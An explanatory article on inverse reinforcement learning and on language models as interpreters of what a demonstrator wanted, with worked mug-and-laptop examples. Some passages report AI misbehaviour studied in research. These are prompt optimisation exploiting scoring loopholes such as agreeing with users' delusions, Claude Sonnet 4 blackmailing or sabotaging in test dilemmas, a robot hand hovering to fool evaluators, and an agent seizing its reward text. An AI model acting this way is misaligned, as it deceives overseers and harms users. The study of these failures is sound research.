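# Using language models to interpret what a demonstrator meant

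## Why demonstrations do not settle what a person wanted

In learning from demonstration, a person, called the demonstrator, performs a task while a computer records it. A program then works out how a machine should act, including in situations the demonstrator never showed. Engineers use this approach when an aim is easier to show than to write down, as with driving a route or carrying a cup across a crowded table. However, a recording of behaviour does not fully determine what the person wanted, no matter how long it is. Some recent systems therefore use a language model to turn the recording into a sentence describing the demonstrator's aim, which guides the machine in new situations.

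The simplest program learns which action the person took in each situation and repeats it, which gives little guidance when the situation differs. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the purpose behind the actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores situations or courses of action, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL starts with examples of behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) was the first formal treatment of this problem. A machine that has the right reward function can make a new plan for a room with a different layout.

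### From a recording to a reward

A recording is a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. For a robot arm with a mug, it includes the position of every joint and object at each moment, which is far more detail than a reward needs. Designers therefore reduce it to features, which are measurable quantities that a reward can depend on. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) had a simulated arm carry a coffee mug across a table, and their features included the arm's horizontal distance from a laptop and its height above the table.

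The reward is then usually a weighted sum:

R(τ) = θ · φ(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + …

Here τ (tau) is a trajectory, φ(τ) (phi) is the list of its feature totals, and θ (theta) is a list of weights, one for each feature. A positive weight means the person wants more of that feature, and a negative weight means they want less. The goal of IRL is to find θ.

To do so it needs a rule that connects what people want with what they do, and the rule has to allow for slips. The most common one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

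P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · φ(τ)) / Z(θ)

The left side is the probability that a demonstrator with weights θ produces trajectory τ. On the right, exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power of the trajectory's reward. Z(θ) is the sum of this quantity over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory 2.718 times as likely. Learning means choosing the θ that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

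Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads. Many distributions over trajectories would reproduce the average feature totals of the demonstrations, and this formula picks the most even of them, so that it adds no preference between trajectories beyond what the features express. (It is exact where actions have certain outcomes. Where chance plays a part, Ziebart and colleagues multiply by the probability of the outcomes, as an approximation.)

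They tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route with 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips outside the training data, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a rule that always picked the fastest road. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) used the same model to train rewards for robot arms.

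### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a person can carry a mug across a table by two routes. The straight route is 5 units long and passes near a laptop for 3 moments. The detour is 7 units long and never comes near it. If each unit of length has a weight of −1 and each moment near the laptop has a weight of −2, the straight route scores −11 and the detour scores −7. The difference of 4 makes the detour e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the straight route, so its probability is 0.98.

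If length instead has a weight of +2 and nearness a weight of 0, the routes earn 10 and 14. The difference is still 4, so the probability of the detour is still 0.98. Someone who protects the laptop and dislikes long routes therefore behaves at this table exactly like someone who enjoys long routes and ignores the laptop, and we could not distinguish them however many times they repeated the task there.

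Ng and Russell use the term degeneracy for the problem that the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of rewards. They assume the demonstrator always acts optimally, so the set even includes a reward of zero for everything, under which every action is optimal. They proposed, as a heuristic, choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by the widest margin. The maximum-entropy model rules out the all-zero reward, which would make every trajectory equally likely, but many other rewards still fit the behaviour. One family of these comes from assigning each situation s a number Φ(s) and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards count for less. The machine loses on leaving a situation what it gained on entering it, so the choice between routes stays the same.

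Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued such changes for several kinds of data and showed that the ambiguity remains even with infinitely many examples. They add that it is often harmless. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome, it doesn't matter which one the program finds. In the table example above, both sets of weights send the robot on the detour.

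Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this reassurance formally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the demonstrator behaves as the maximum-entropy model assumes, and the machine works in the environment where the demonstrations took place, then any reward that IRL infers will rank all ways of behaving as the true reward does. Both conditions are hard to meet, because people do not err as neatly as the formula describes, and the usual reason for learning a reward is to use it in a new environment.

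### Behaviour does not separate goals from mistakes

The maximum-entropy model assumes that people make mistakes at random and make worse mistakes less often. But real mistakes have patterns. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An observer who does not know how a person errs has to infer from a single record of behavior both what the person wants and how the person turns wants into actions.

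Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this double inference in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the link between wants and actions a planner. A planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain a person if the planner turns that reward function into the policy the person follows.

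Take a single decision. A demonstrator with a mug in hand can go around a laptop or over it, and goes around. Here are two explanations:

| Explanation | Reward for going around | Reward for going over | Planner's rule | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the laptop safe and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Take the highest reward | Around |
| Wants the laptop at risk and chooses as badly as possible | −1 | 0 | Take the lowest reward | Around |

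The same reversal works for every decision the person could face, so the two explanations predict the same behaviour from the person in every environment. They lead to different behaviour when a robot is given the reward, because the robot uses its own planner, which a designer built to maximise reward. The robot carries the mug around the laptop if it is given the rewards in the upper row, and over the laptop if it is given those in the lower row.

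Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and return that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. More data would not help, because they already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

Most of their paper explains why preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both adds very little to the program, so an explanation and its reverse are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are also among the simplest. One pairs a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's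 policy, and this one contains almost nothing else. A believable account must contain more, such as how strongly a bias affects a particular choice. This last claim is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, and the simplicity results assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Even with these caveats, the simplicity rule offers no good way to choose between a reward and its opposite in the mug case.

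Nobody watching the demonstrator would believe the lower row of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's aims all the time and often agree. They argue that this agreement comes from shared beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. People cannot have acquired those beliefs from observing behaviour alone. IRL can work well once somebody has supplied such assumptions, but its results are only as good as the assumptions.

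How accurate the assumptions about a demonstrator need to be depends on what the learned reward must do. Skalse and Abate show that if it must correctly rank all ways of behaving, the maximum-entropy model tolerates a wrong guess about how noisy the demonstrator is and no other kind of error. If it only needs to identify the best behaviour, a related model, which applies the exponential rule to single actions instead of whole trajectories, works for any demonstrator who could take any available action but favours the best ones. But Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, cite a result that in tasks with continuous actions, such as moving an arm, arbitrarily small errors in the model of the person can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward's parameters. They also point out that people sometimes gesture to convey a goal, and a gesture does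 not optimise the goal at all. They propose training on examples of behaviour whose true rewards are already known. The labels then replace the assumption about how behaviour relates to reward, as long as new demonstrators behave like those in the training data.

### Rewards that agree on the examples disagree on new cases

Even if the model of the demonstrator is exactly right, ambiguity about the weights can cause problems when the scene changes. In the two-route example, both sets of weights favour the detour while the laptop is on the table, so it doesn't matter which set the robot uses. If the laptop is removed, the weights of −1 and −2 favour the straight route, by −5 to −7, but the weights of +2 and 0 still favour the detour, by 14 to 10. The robot's route then depends on which set it uses.

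More generally, Skalse and Abate proved that, for the standard models of demonstrators, the learned reward is not guaranteed to lead to the same behaviour as the true reward if the effects of actions or the discount factor change. Even a slight change can make the two rewards differ as much as the paper's distance measure allows. This is the worst case, and the difference may be smaller in practice.

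Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations from as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. Their program requests demonstrations from each available environment in turn, then from those predicted to reveal most about the reward. It learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. But the guarantees assume that the expert acts near-optimally in a known way, so the problem of telling goals from mistakes remains. They also assume that the designer already knows every feature the reward depends on.

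That assumption is least reliable when the robot meets new objects. Amin and colleagues describe a person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage. If nobody listed "damaged by water" as a feature, moving the laptop around the table will not reveal what the person meant. They distinguish this from a second failure, in which the reward is right for the objects in the demonstrations but gives arbitrary scores to unfamiliar ones. For example, a reward learned from packing a paintbrush may score modelling clay almost at random, though both belong in a bag for art class.

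### A worked case: the mug and the laptop

Bayes' rule shows how much a demonstration contributes and how much was there before it. Call the demonstration D and a hypothesis about the person's aim h. Then

P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the demonstration. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that aim would act as the person did. The sum runs over all the hypotheses h′, and the result, P(h | D), is the posterior.

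Suppose a person steers a mug around a laptop, and there are three hypotheses about what they wanted: "keep liquids away from electronics", "avoid this laptop" and "take curved paths", with priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If each hypothesis gives the detour a probability of 0.5, multiplying the priors by that likelihood gives 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives a posterior of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the same as the prior. Ten more demonstrations of the same kind would change nothing, because the equal likelihoods cancel every time.

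| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | Mug near a phone | Book near the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep liquids away from electronics | 0.7 | 0.7 | Keep clear of the phone | Go straight past |
| Avoid this laptop | 0.2 | 0.2 | Go straight past | Keep clear of the laptop |
| Take curved paths | 0.1 | 0.1 | Curve, wherever the phone is | Curve, wherever the laptop is |

A robot that acts on the most likely hypothesis will protect the phone. If the priors of the first two rows were swapped, the same recording would lead it to carry the mug straight past the phone. The "70% confident" in the output comes entirely from the priors, but an engineer could easily think the program learned it from the recording.

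A different demonstration would be more informative. Suppose the person next carries a book straight over the laptop, which has a probability of 0.8 if the aim is to protect electronics from liquids and 0.05 under either alternative. The posterior for protecting electronics rises to about 0.97. Even then, Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses that somebody wrote down. An unlisted hypothesis, "keep this mug away from this laptop", fits both demonstrations perfectly but would not protect the phone.

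### The generalization prior

The generalization prior is the set of assumptions from outside the demonstrations that determine how a learned reward applies to new situations. In the worked case, it consists of the three starting probabilities and the choice to consider only those three hypotheses. Every system that applies a learned reward to new situations has such a prior, whether or not its designers wrote it down.

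A designer also cannot stay neutral among the rewards that fit a demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they choose among these rewards. Some methods pick any one of them. Others guard against the worst of them, which can make the machine very cautious. A third group averages over them, which requires weights. The paper shows that weighting all rewards within fixed bounds equally, the obvious choice, treats some behaviours as likelier than others before anyone has demonstrated anything.

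In practice, the prior most often comes from features chosen by hand. A robot whose features are distances to named objects can learn to avoid the laptop, but it cannot represent "liquid" or "electronic", so the hypothesis with a prior of 0.7 above would effectively start at zero. Peng and colleagues observe that a well-chosen list of features lets a robot learn from few demonstrations, but that writing one is laborious for experts and novices alike.

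A preference for simple rewards is another source. Ziebart and colleagues' training procedure tends to shrink weights towards zero, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors of sparsity (few non-zero entries) and low rank, a related kind of simplicity. But what counts as simple depends on the features. If the features are distances, "avoid this laptop" takes one weight and the broader aim takes many, so the preference would favour the narrower aim.

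Other systems extend a reward to a new object by treating it like the familiar object with the most similar appearance or name. Amin and colleagues show how this goes wrong for a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush. The object that looks most like the paintbrush may be a scrubber, and the one with the closest name may be a toothbrush. Modelling clay resembles the paintbrush in neither way, yet the person would want it in the bag. Which objects belong together also depends on the person's aim. Clay belongs with the paintbrush if the person is packing art supplies, but not if they are setting aside painting supplies. A fixed measure of resemblance cannot group objects correctly for both aims, so Amin and colleagues have a language model state the aim first.

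## Arguments for and against a language model as the source of the prior

A builder can get a generalization prior by writing features by hand, collecting demonstrations in more varied places, asking the demonstrator, or having a language model state what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. A language model in that role is an interpreter, and its statement is a reading.

A language model is useful as the source of the prior when the machine will encounter things that were not in the demonstrations and the designer cannot list in advance what matters about them. If the machine will work among the objects in the demonstrations, and every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same behaviour there, the model mostly adds another source of error.

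### How much authority a reading has

The builder must also decide how much to rely on the language model's interpretation of a demonstration. It can supply hypotheses to test against other evidence, limit what the reward may depend on, or determine the reward in new cases without other evidence.

| Authority | What the interpreter supplies | What can correct a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Possible aims, perhaps with starting probabilities | More demonstrations, or the person's answer |
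| Restrict | A relevance mask, which lists what the reward should respond to and what it should ignore | Only a change to the mask, because demonstrations cannot bring back an excluded feature |
| Decide | Scores or choices for situations without demonstrations | Nothing, unless someone checks the results |

In the mug and laptop example, suppose the interpreter misreads the detour and gives "avoid this laptop" a probability of 0.7, "keep liquids away from electronics" 0.2 and "take curved paths" 0.1. The person then carries a book straight over the laptop. With the same likelihoods as before, the probability of the liquids hypothesis rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so one informative demonstration can overturn a bad proposal.

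Now suppose the interpreter could restrict the hypotheses, and its mask left out whether the carried object holds liquid. The robot could not represent the correct hypothesis. After the same demonstration, the probability of "avoid this laptop" would be 0.875, and a hundred more demonstrations with books would not change it. The only warning sign would be that the book's path had only a 5% chance under both remaining hypotheses. A builder who uses masks should track how well the permitted rewards explain the demonstrations, and suspect the mask when they explain them badly. An interpreter that decides alone gives no such warning, because when the robot first encounters a phone, there is no demonstration with a phone to contradict the interpretation.

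### The case for: language models have absorbed the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can infer a person's goals from behaviour only if the observer already has assumptions about people. Armstrong later proposed language models as a source of those assumptions.

The proposal responds to an objection from Stuart Russell, who doubted that the theorem mattered in practice. His example was Garry Kasparov, who won a game of chess against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be ridiculous to conclude that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agreed, but recalled trying to lose at chess to a young daughter without making it obvious, and sometimes failing. A player who makes some weak moves and wins may have wanted either result. Observers can tell the cases apart by context, such as the opponent and the prize, if they know what that context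 implies about people's aims. Human writing is full of that knowledge, so a language model trained on that writing should have learned it.

Armstrong tried this on GPT-3, an early language model far weaker than today's. Two prompts described the same inferior queen move in different contexts. When Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000, GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to win. When he was playing his young daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning. The difference in the answers came from the context, but the test was easy because the second prompt mentioned that Kasparov was trying to encourage her to play, which is most of the answer.

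In the discussion that followed, one reader got the same results from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, but the original GPT-3 gave a wide range of unhelpful answers. The assumptions an interpreter applies may therefore depend on who gave the feedback and what the company asked them to reward. They may also change when the company releases a new version.

### Keeping the prior in words that people can inspect

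Another argument for using language is that people can read it. A neural network fitted to examples extends them to new cases by assumptions that nobody wrote down. Paul Christiano proposed a scheme called "learning the prior", which puts those assumptions into a text. Beth Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains it with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photos every husky stands on snow, but some of the new photos show huskies on grass. A network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky". A person would never believe that rule, and the scheme uses this fact as follows:

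1. A search generates candidate instructions, z, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf".
2. People judge how plausible the instructions are, in practice by comparing two candidates at a time. A model learns to imitate these judgements.
3. People judge how likely a label y is for a photo x if the instructions are true. A second model learns to imitate those judgements.
4. The search picks the instructions with the highest total score:

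   log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

The first term is the plausibility from step 2, and the sum measures how well the instructions predict the labels across all the labelled photos. In step 5, people use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photos, and a third model learns from those labels to label the rest.

The models imitate people only on cases like the ones they trained on. The step from snow to grass depends on human judgement about the instructions.

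If the wolf rule and the snow rule predict the labels equally well, the prior determines which scores higher. If people find the wolf rule 1,000 times as plausible, its log score is higher by ln(1,000), or about 6.9. However, the score includes plausibility only once but adds a term for fit with every photo. If the snow rule made each correct label just 1.1 times as likely, it would gain about 0.095 per photo and have the higher score after 73 photos. So it is still worth reading the highest-scoring instructions before using them.

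Barnes calls the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Searching over long texts is hard, and people may not have time to read the result. Some knowledge may be impossible to express in words, such as what a network has learned about how proteins fold.

Like learning the prior, an interpreter puts the prior into words, but it lacks several of that scheme's safeguards. It usually relies on its own judgement of whether a reading is plausible, whereas learning the prior has people judge the instructions. The scheme also scores instructions by how well they predict every label, while an interpreter can produce a fluent sentence that nobody has tested against the recording. An interpreter's reading is often turned directly into a reward, without people first applying it to a sample of new cases as they do in the scheme. A builder can restore these checks by having the person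 rank several readings, scoring each reading on how well it predicts the demonstrations, and asking the person to judge some new cases.

Even then, a demonstration differs from a label such as "husky", which states a fact about the photo, because the demonstrator may have acted clumsily or on a false belief. Scoring an interpretation against the demonstration therefore requires a model of how people turn aims into actions.

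Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested whether people can inspect and edit what a system has learned when it is stored as text. They built three tasks whose scoring rules had loopholes. One rule rewarded a chatbot for agreeing with delusions, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. One language model then repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to raise the second model's score. Instructions that led to frequent cheating usually described the trick openly. Models that learned the same tricks by reinforcement learning, which stores them in a network's weights, mentioned them less consistently in their reasoning. When a further model deleted the passages describing the tricks from the instructions, cheating fell and performance on the intended task rose.

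The results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because in most runs the rewriting model was told to look for loopholes, and the deleting model was told which trick to remove. In two of the three tasks, no instructions fully matched reinforcement learning.

A useful warning for interpreters is that a text records what someone had to add to a model's habits, but not the habits themselves. In an early version of one task, the chatbot was supposed to criticise its own answers but rarely did, whatever its instructions said, so the instructions never needed to mention avoiding criticism. Similarly, "Keep liquids away from electronics" may be a perfect reading of what a demonstrator meant, but if the model that applies it does not count hearing aids as electronics, nobody will discover that by inspecting the sentence.

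### Whether stated reasons change how a system generalizes

The most direct evidence that verbal reasons affect generalization comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained it on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

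| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| The same approach with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

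Adding reasons helped much more than showing the right action thousands of times, which helped only a little. The advice set is the most striking case, because the user faces the dilemma there and the assistant only talks about it. The model trained on this set also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

Claude created the advice by drafting a response and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. But rewriting can improve a response in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ethical reasoning. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot fully explain several of their results.

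This supports one part of the case for interpreters, that a system can learn more from actions with reasons than from actions alone. It does not show that a model can work out the reasons, because Claude's came from a document whose writers knew what they wanted, whereas an interpreter has to guess. If wrong reasons generalize as widely as right ones, which the experiments did not test, a misreading could do more damage than plain imitation. For example, a robot that learned a false reason for the detour could make mistakes in every room, while one that only imitated it would make them near laptops. The learner in these experiments was also a language model, so the results may not carry over to a robot whose reward is a formula.

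### Whether the words keep their meaning

Armstrong objected at the outset that a language model works on descriptions. It may write fluently about human flourishing without its words "human" and "flourishing" referring to what people mean by them, especially in situations unlike any that people have written about. This is the symbol grounding problem, the question of what connects a word to the things it stands for.

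One reader replied that text already reflects the world. "Dogs are mammals" is more common than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so a model that predicts text well must learn a lot about dogs. The reader also expected concepts that match natural divisions in the world to extend to new cases fairly easily. Others pointed out that people themselves disagree about what flourishing is.

The reply is mostly convincing for household robots. Capable language models can correctly interpret a word like "laptop", and a builder can test doubtful cases, such as whether a sealed bottle counts as a liquid. The builder must separately test whether the robot can recognise the bottle through its cameras. The objection remains convincing for aims like "make the patient comfortable", because the people checking the model's answers may disagree with each other.

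A related worry is that when a machine maximises a reward that depends on words, the meaning of a goal such as "ensure human flourishing" could drift towards something easier to achieve. The reply in the same discussion was that this happens only if the maximising system also controls the system that interprets the words. A language model that only interprets the words gains nothing from changing their meaning, but a separate optimiser can still fool it. An older proposal, to train an agent to bring about states of the world that match a verbal description, had the same problem, because an agent rewarded for receiving the text "you did what we wanted" does best by seizing control of the text.

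A builder can deal with part of this by fixing the interpretation before training starts, so that the machine cannot change it later. But this does not protect whatever applies the interpretation to each new scene. If a classifier decides whether a cup is near electronics, the machine may find camera angles from which the classifier gets it wrong.

### Predicting behaviour from goals instead

Another reader of Armstrong's proposal questioned whether a language model should infer goals directly from behaviour. Text that says "this person did X, so their goal must be Y" is rare, and often wrong or incomplete, because goals are harder to put into words than behaviour. A language model might therefore be better at predicting what someone with a given goal would do, and the builder could use those predictions to work back from the demonstrator's behaviour to the goal.

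If the builder has a list of possible aims, there is a simple way to invert a language model in practice. The model estimates how likely the demonstration is under each aim, and Bayes' rule combines those estimates with the prior probability of each aim. Unlike asking the model for the goal directly, this separates how well an aim explains the recording from how plausible the aim was beforehand. If three aims explain a detour in the demonstration equally well, the builder can see the tie, which a single confident answer would hide.

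The method still needs a prior, because something must supply the list of aims and break the ties. The same language model may do this. The method also depends on accurate predictions of how people behave, so it matters how much harm a small prediction error can do.

### How errors about the person become errors in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any recording and any assumed model, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose reward parameters are far from those the program infers. The squared error is more than half its maximum possible value.

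In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, sets the reward, with a high θ favouring high numbers. The recording contains one choice, the number 1, so the program infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0 and the person likes low numbers, but they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1, and the recorded choice happened to come from it. The interval is so narrow that the person rarely picks from it, so their overall behaviour almost matches the program's model of them.

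Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, because the person's bias has to sit at exactly the recorded actions. Under a further condition they proved a reassuring bound:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*. On the right, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the person's real behaviour π* is from the assumed behaviour π̃, averaged over the situations the person reaches, and is zero when they match. The constant c describes how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. With a divergence of 0.01 and c = 0.5, the average squared distance is at most 0.04. With c = 0.001, the limit is 20, which is useless if the parameters run from 0 to 1.

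The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if an action becomes less preferred as a parameter rises, it cannot become more preferred again as the parameter rises further. They give a small navigation task that violates this natural-sounding condition. Going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Their experiments were encouraging. They simulated people who underestimated the role of chance, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. They also recorded 10 volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The volunteers often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to their real behaviour. But each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the pad.

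Skalse and Abate reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They proved that if the reward can be almost anything, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one when the model is even slightly wrong about the person's behaviour. They measured closeness with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all ways of behaving identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), treated an inferred reward as either equivalent to the true one or not, so it could not separate small errors from large ones.

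Suppose, for example, that one person values moving the mug around the laptop 0.01 more than moving it over, and another values it 0.01 less. Under the usual exponential rule, they go around with probabilities of 0.5025 and 0.4975. Their behaviour is almost the same although their preferences are opposite, so a small error can lead to mistaking one preference for the other. In this example, the mistake would matter very little to either person, because they hardly care which way the mug goes.

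Errors about the discount factor are more troubling. The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which let different rewards fit the same behaviour, cancel out only if γ is the person's real discount factor. If the program assumes 0.90 and the real value is 0.91, each move leaves a remainder of 0.01 times Φ(s′). When Φ(s′) is 1,000, the remainder is 10, which can outweigh everything the person cares about. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. The same is true of errors about the effects of actions.

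They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Two rewards can have very similar parameters and still rank behaviour in opposite orders, as the rewards of the two indifferent people do. The bound also assumes that the data determine a single reward, which they rarely do in practice.

Much of the disagreement is about how widely the reward can vary. When the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, Φ cannot be huge and small errors stay small, but they may not stay small when the reward can be almost anything. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards could remove the troublesome pairs, provided that the true reward stays in the set. This is the best formal argument for letting an interpreter restrict what a reward depends on. The condition is just as important, because a mask that excludes what the person cares about excludes the true reward too.

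The kind of error the demonstrator makes matters too. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared programs that knew how a simulated person was irrational with programs that always assumed near-optimal choices with random slips. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider. The program that assumes random slips concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. A language model could help by naming the likely mistake, although language models also tend to treat people as more rational than they are.

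### Modelling what the person believed

The short-sighted walker never took the better reward into account, so they did not reject it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to represent such gaps explicitly. They study people who score a machine's behaviour, and begin with a well-known failure in which a simulated robot hand, meant to grasp a ball, sometimes just hovered between the ball and the camera. The evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave it good scores, so it learned to hover. A program with an accurate model of the evaluators' beliefs could have attributed the good scores to grasping rather than hovering.

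In their model, a person gives each feature of an episode a weight. The episode's true value is the sum of each weight times how strongly that feature is actually present. The person's score uses the same weights, but multiplies them by how strongly the person believes each feature is present. If the beliefs are known, the program can solve for the weights from the scores.

Suppose the features are "ball grasped" and "hand near ball", with weights of 10 and 1. In the misleading video, the hand is only near the ball, but the evaluator believes both features are present and gives a score of 11. A program that ignores the evaluator's beliefs would assign a weight of 11 to being near the ball. A program that accounts for those beliefs can infer only that the two weights add up to 11. If the evaluator then gives a score of 1 to a second video, in which they can see that the hand is near the ball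 but not holding it, the second program can work out both weights. If every video had left the evaluator believing that both features were present, the weights would have stayed ambiguous. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity about the value of episodes disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations are varied enough to cover, in combination, every mix of features that can occur.

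Nobody has a complete list of the features a person thinks in, or knows exactly what the person believes. The paper therefore shows that a richer model can stand in for the true one, as long as its features can be translated linearly into the person's in a way that is consistent with the person's beliefs. It suggests building the richer model from the internal representations of large pretrained models. This proposal is preliminary, and the paper has not tested it. It would also bring back much of the dependence on a trained model that comes with using an interpreter.

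Separating a demonstrator's beliefs from their wants is useful even without the mathematics. Suppose a demonstrator carries a mug over a laptop because they think the mug is empty. An interpreter asked only for the aim may infer that the person does not mind liquids near electronics. If the builder asks the interpreter separately for the person's beliefs and wants, the output includes "thought the mug was empty" as a separate statement, which the person can confirm or correct.

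## Choosing what the reward may depend on

An interpreter can name the features a reward should respond to and leave IRL to work out from the demonstrations how much weight each one gets. A language model's training covers a lot about coffee and laptops, but not how long a detour this particular person would accept to keep them apart. In *ELEMENTAL*, Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024) describe a system that divides the work this way, and argue that setting weights involves subtle numerical trade-offs that language models handle poorly.

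If the interpreter's list leaves out something the person cares about, the damage depends on how the system uses that list. The ALGAE method starts with an incomplete list of features and adds to it, while Masked IRL starts with everything the robot records and marks what to ignore.

### ALGAE: adding one feature at a time

Peng and colleagues developed ALGAE in 2024. It repeats the following loop:

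1. Fit weights to the current features by maximum-entropy IRL, and find the trajectory that scores highest under the resulting reward.
2. Show a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) that trajectory beside the demonstration, along with the task, the scene and the features already on the list. Ask for one more feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
3. Have the model write code that computes this feature from the recorded positions.
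4. Add the feature to the list, refit the weights and find the new best trajectory.
5. Stop if that trajectory is close enough to the demonstration. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose the list starts with path length alone. The best trajectory then runs straight over the laptop, but the person went around it. The model proposes the horizontal distance to the laptop and writes a function for it:

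d = √((x_mug − x_laptop)² + (y_mug − y_laptop)²)

IRL gives d a positive weight, and the new best trajectory goes around the laptop. If that trajectory tips the mug and the person's did not, the next comparison can reveal the difference in the mug's tilt.

The robot's best trajectory serves as the default, or reference trajectory, and comparing the demonstration with it shows what the person did differently. In the arm experiments, each demonstration contained 2,037 numbers (97 at each of 21 moments), and very few of them related to the person's preference. The comparison replaces the question of what the person wanted with the easier question of why the two trajectories differ.

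However, a comparison reveals only differences. If the reference also keeps the mug upright, the pair gives no evidence that the person cares about spilling. ALGAE can recover from this because its reference changes whenever the reward does. The wording of the prompt also matters. Peng and colleagues labelled the demonstration "correct" and the robot's trajectory "incorrect", which steers the model away from concluding that the person made a mistake. They also asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1, but the loop they describe doesn't use the rating.

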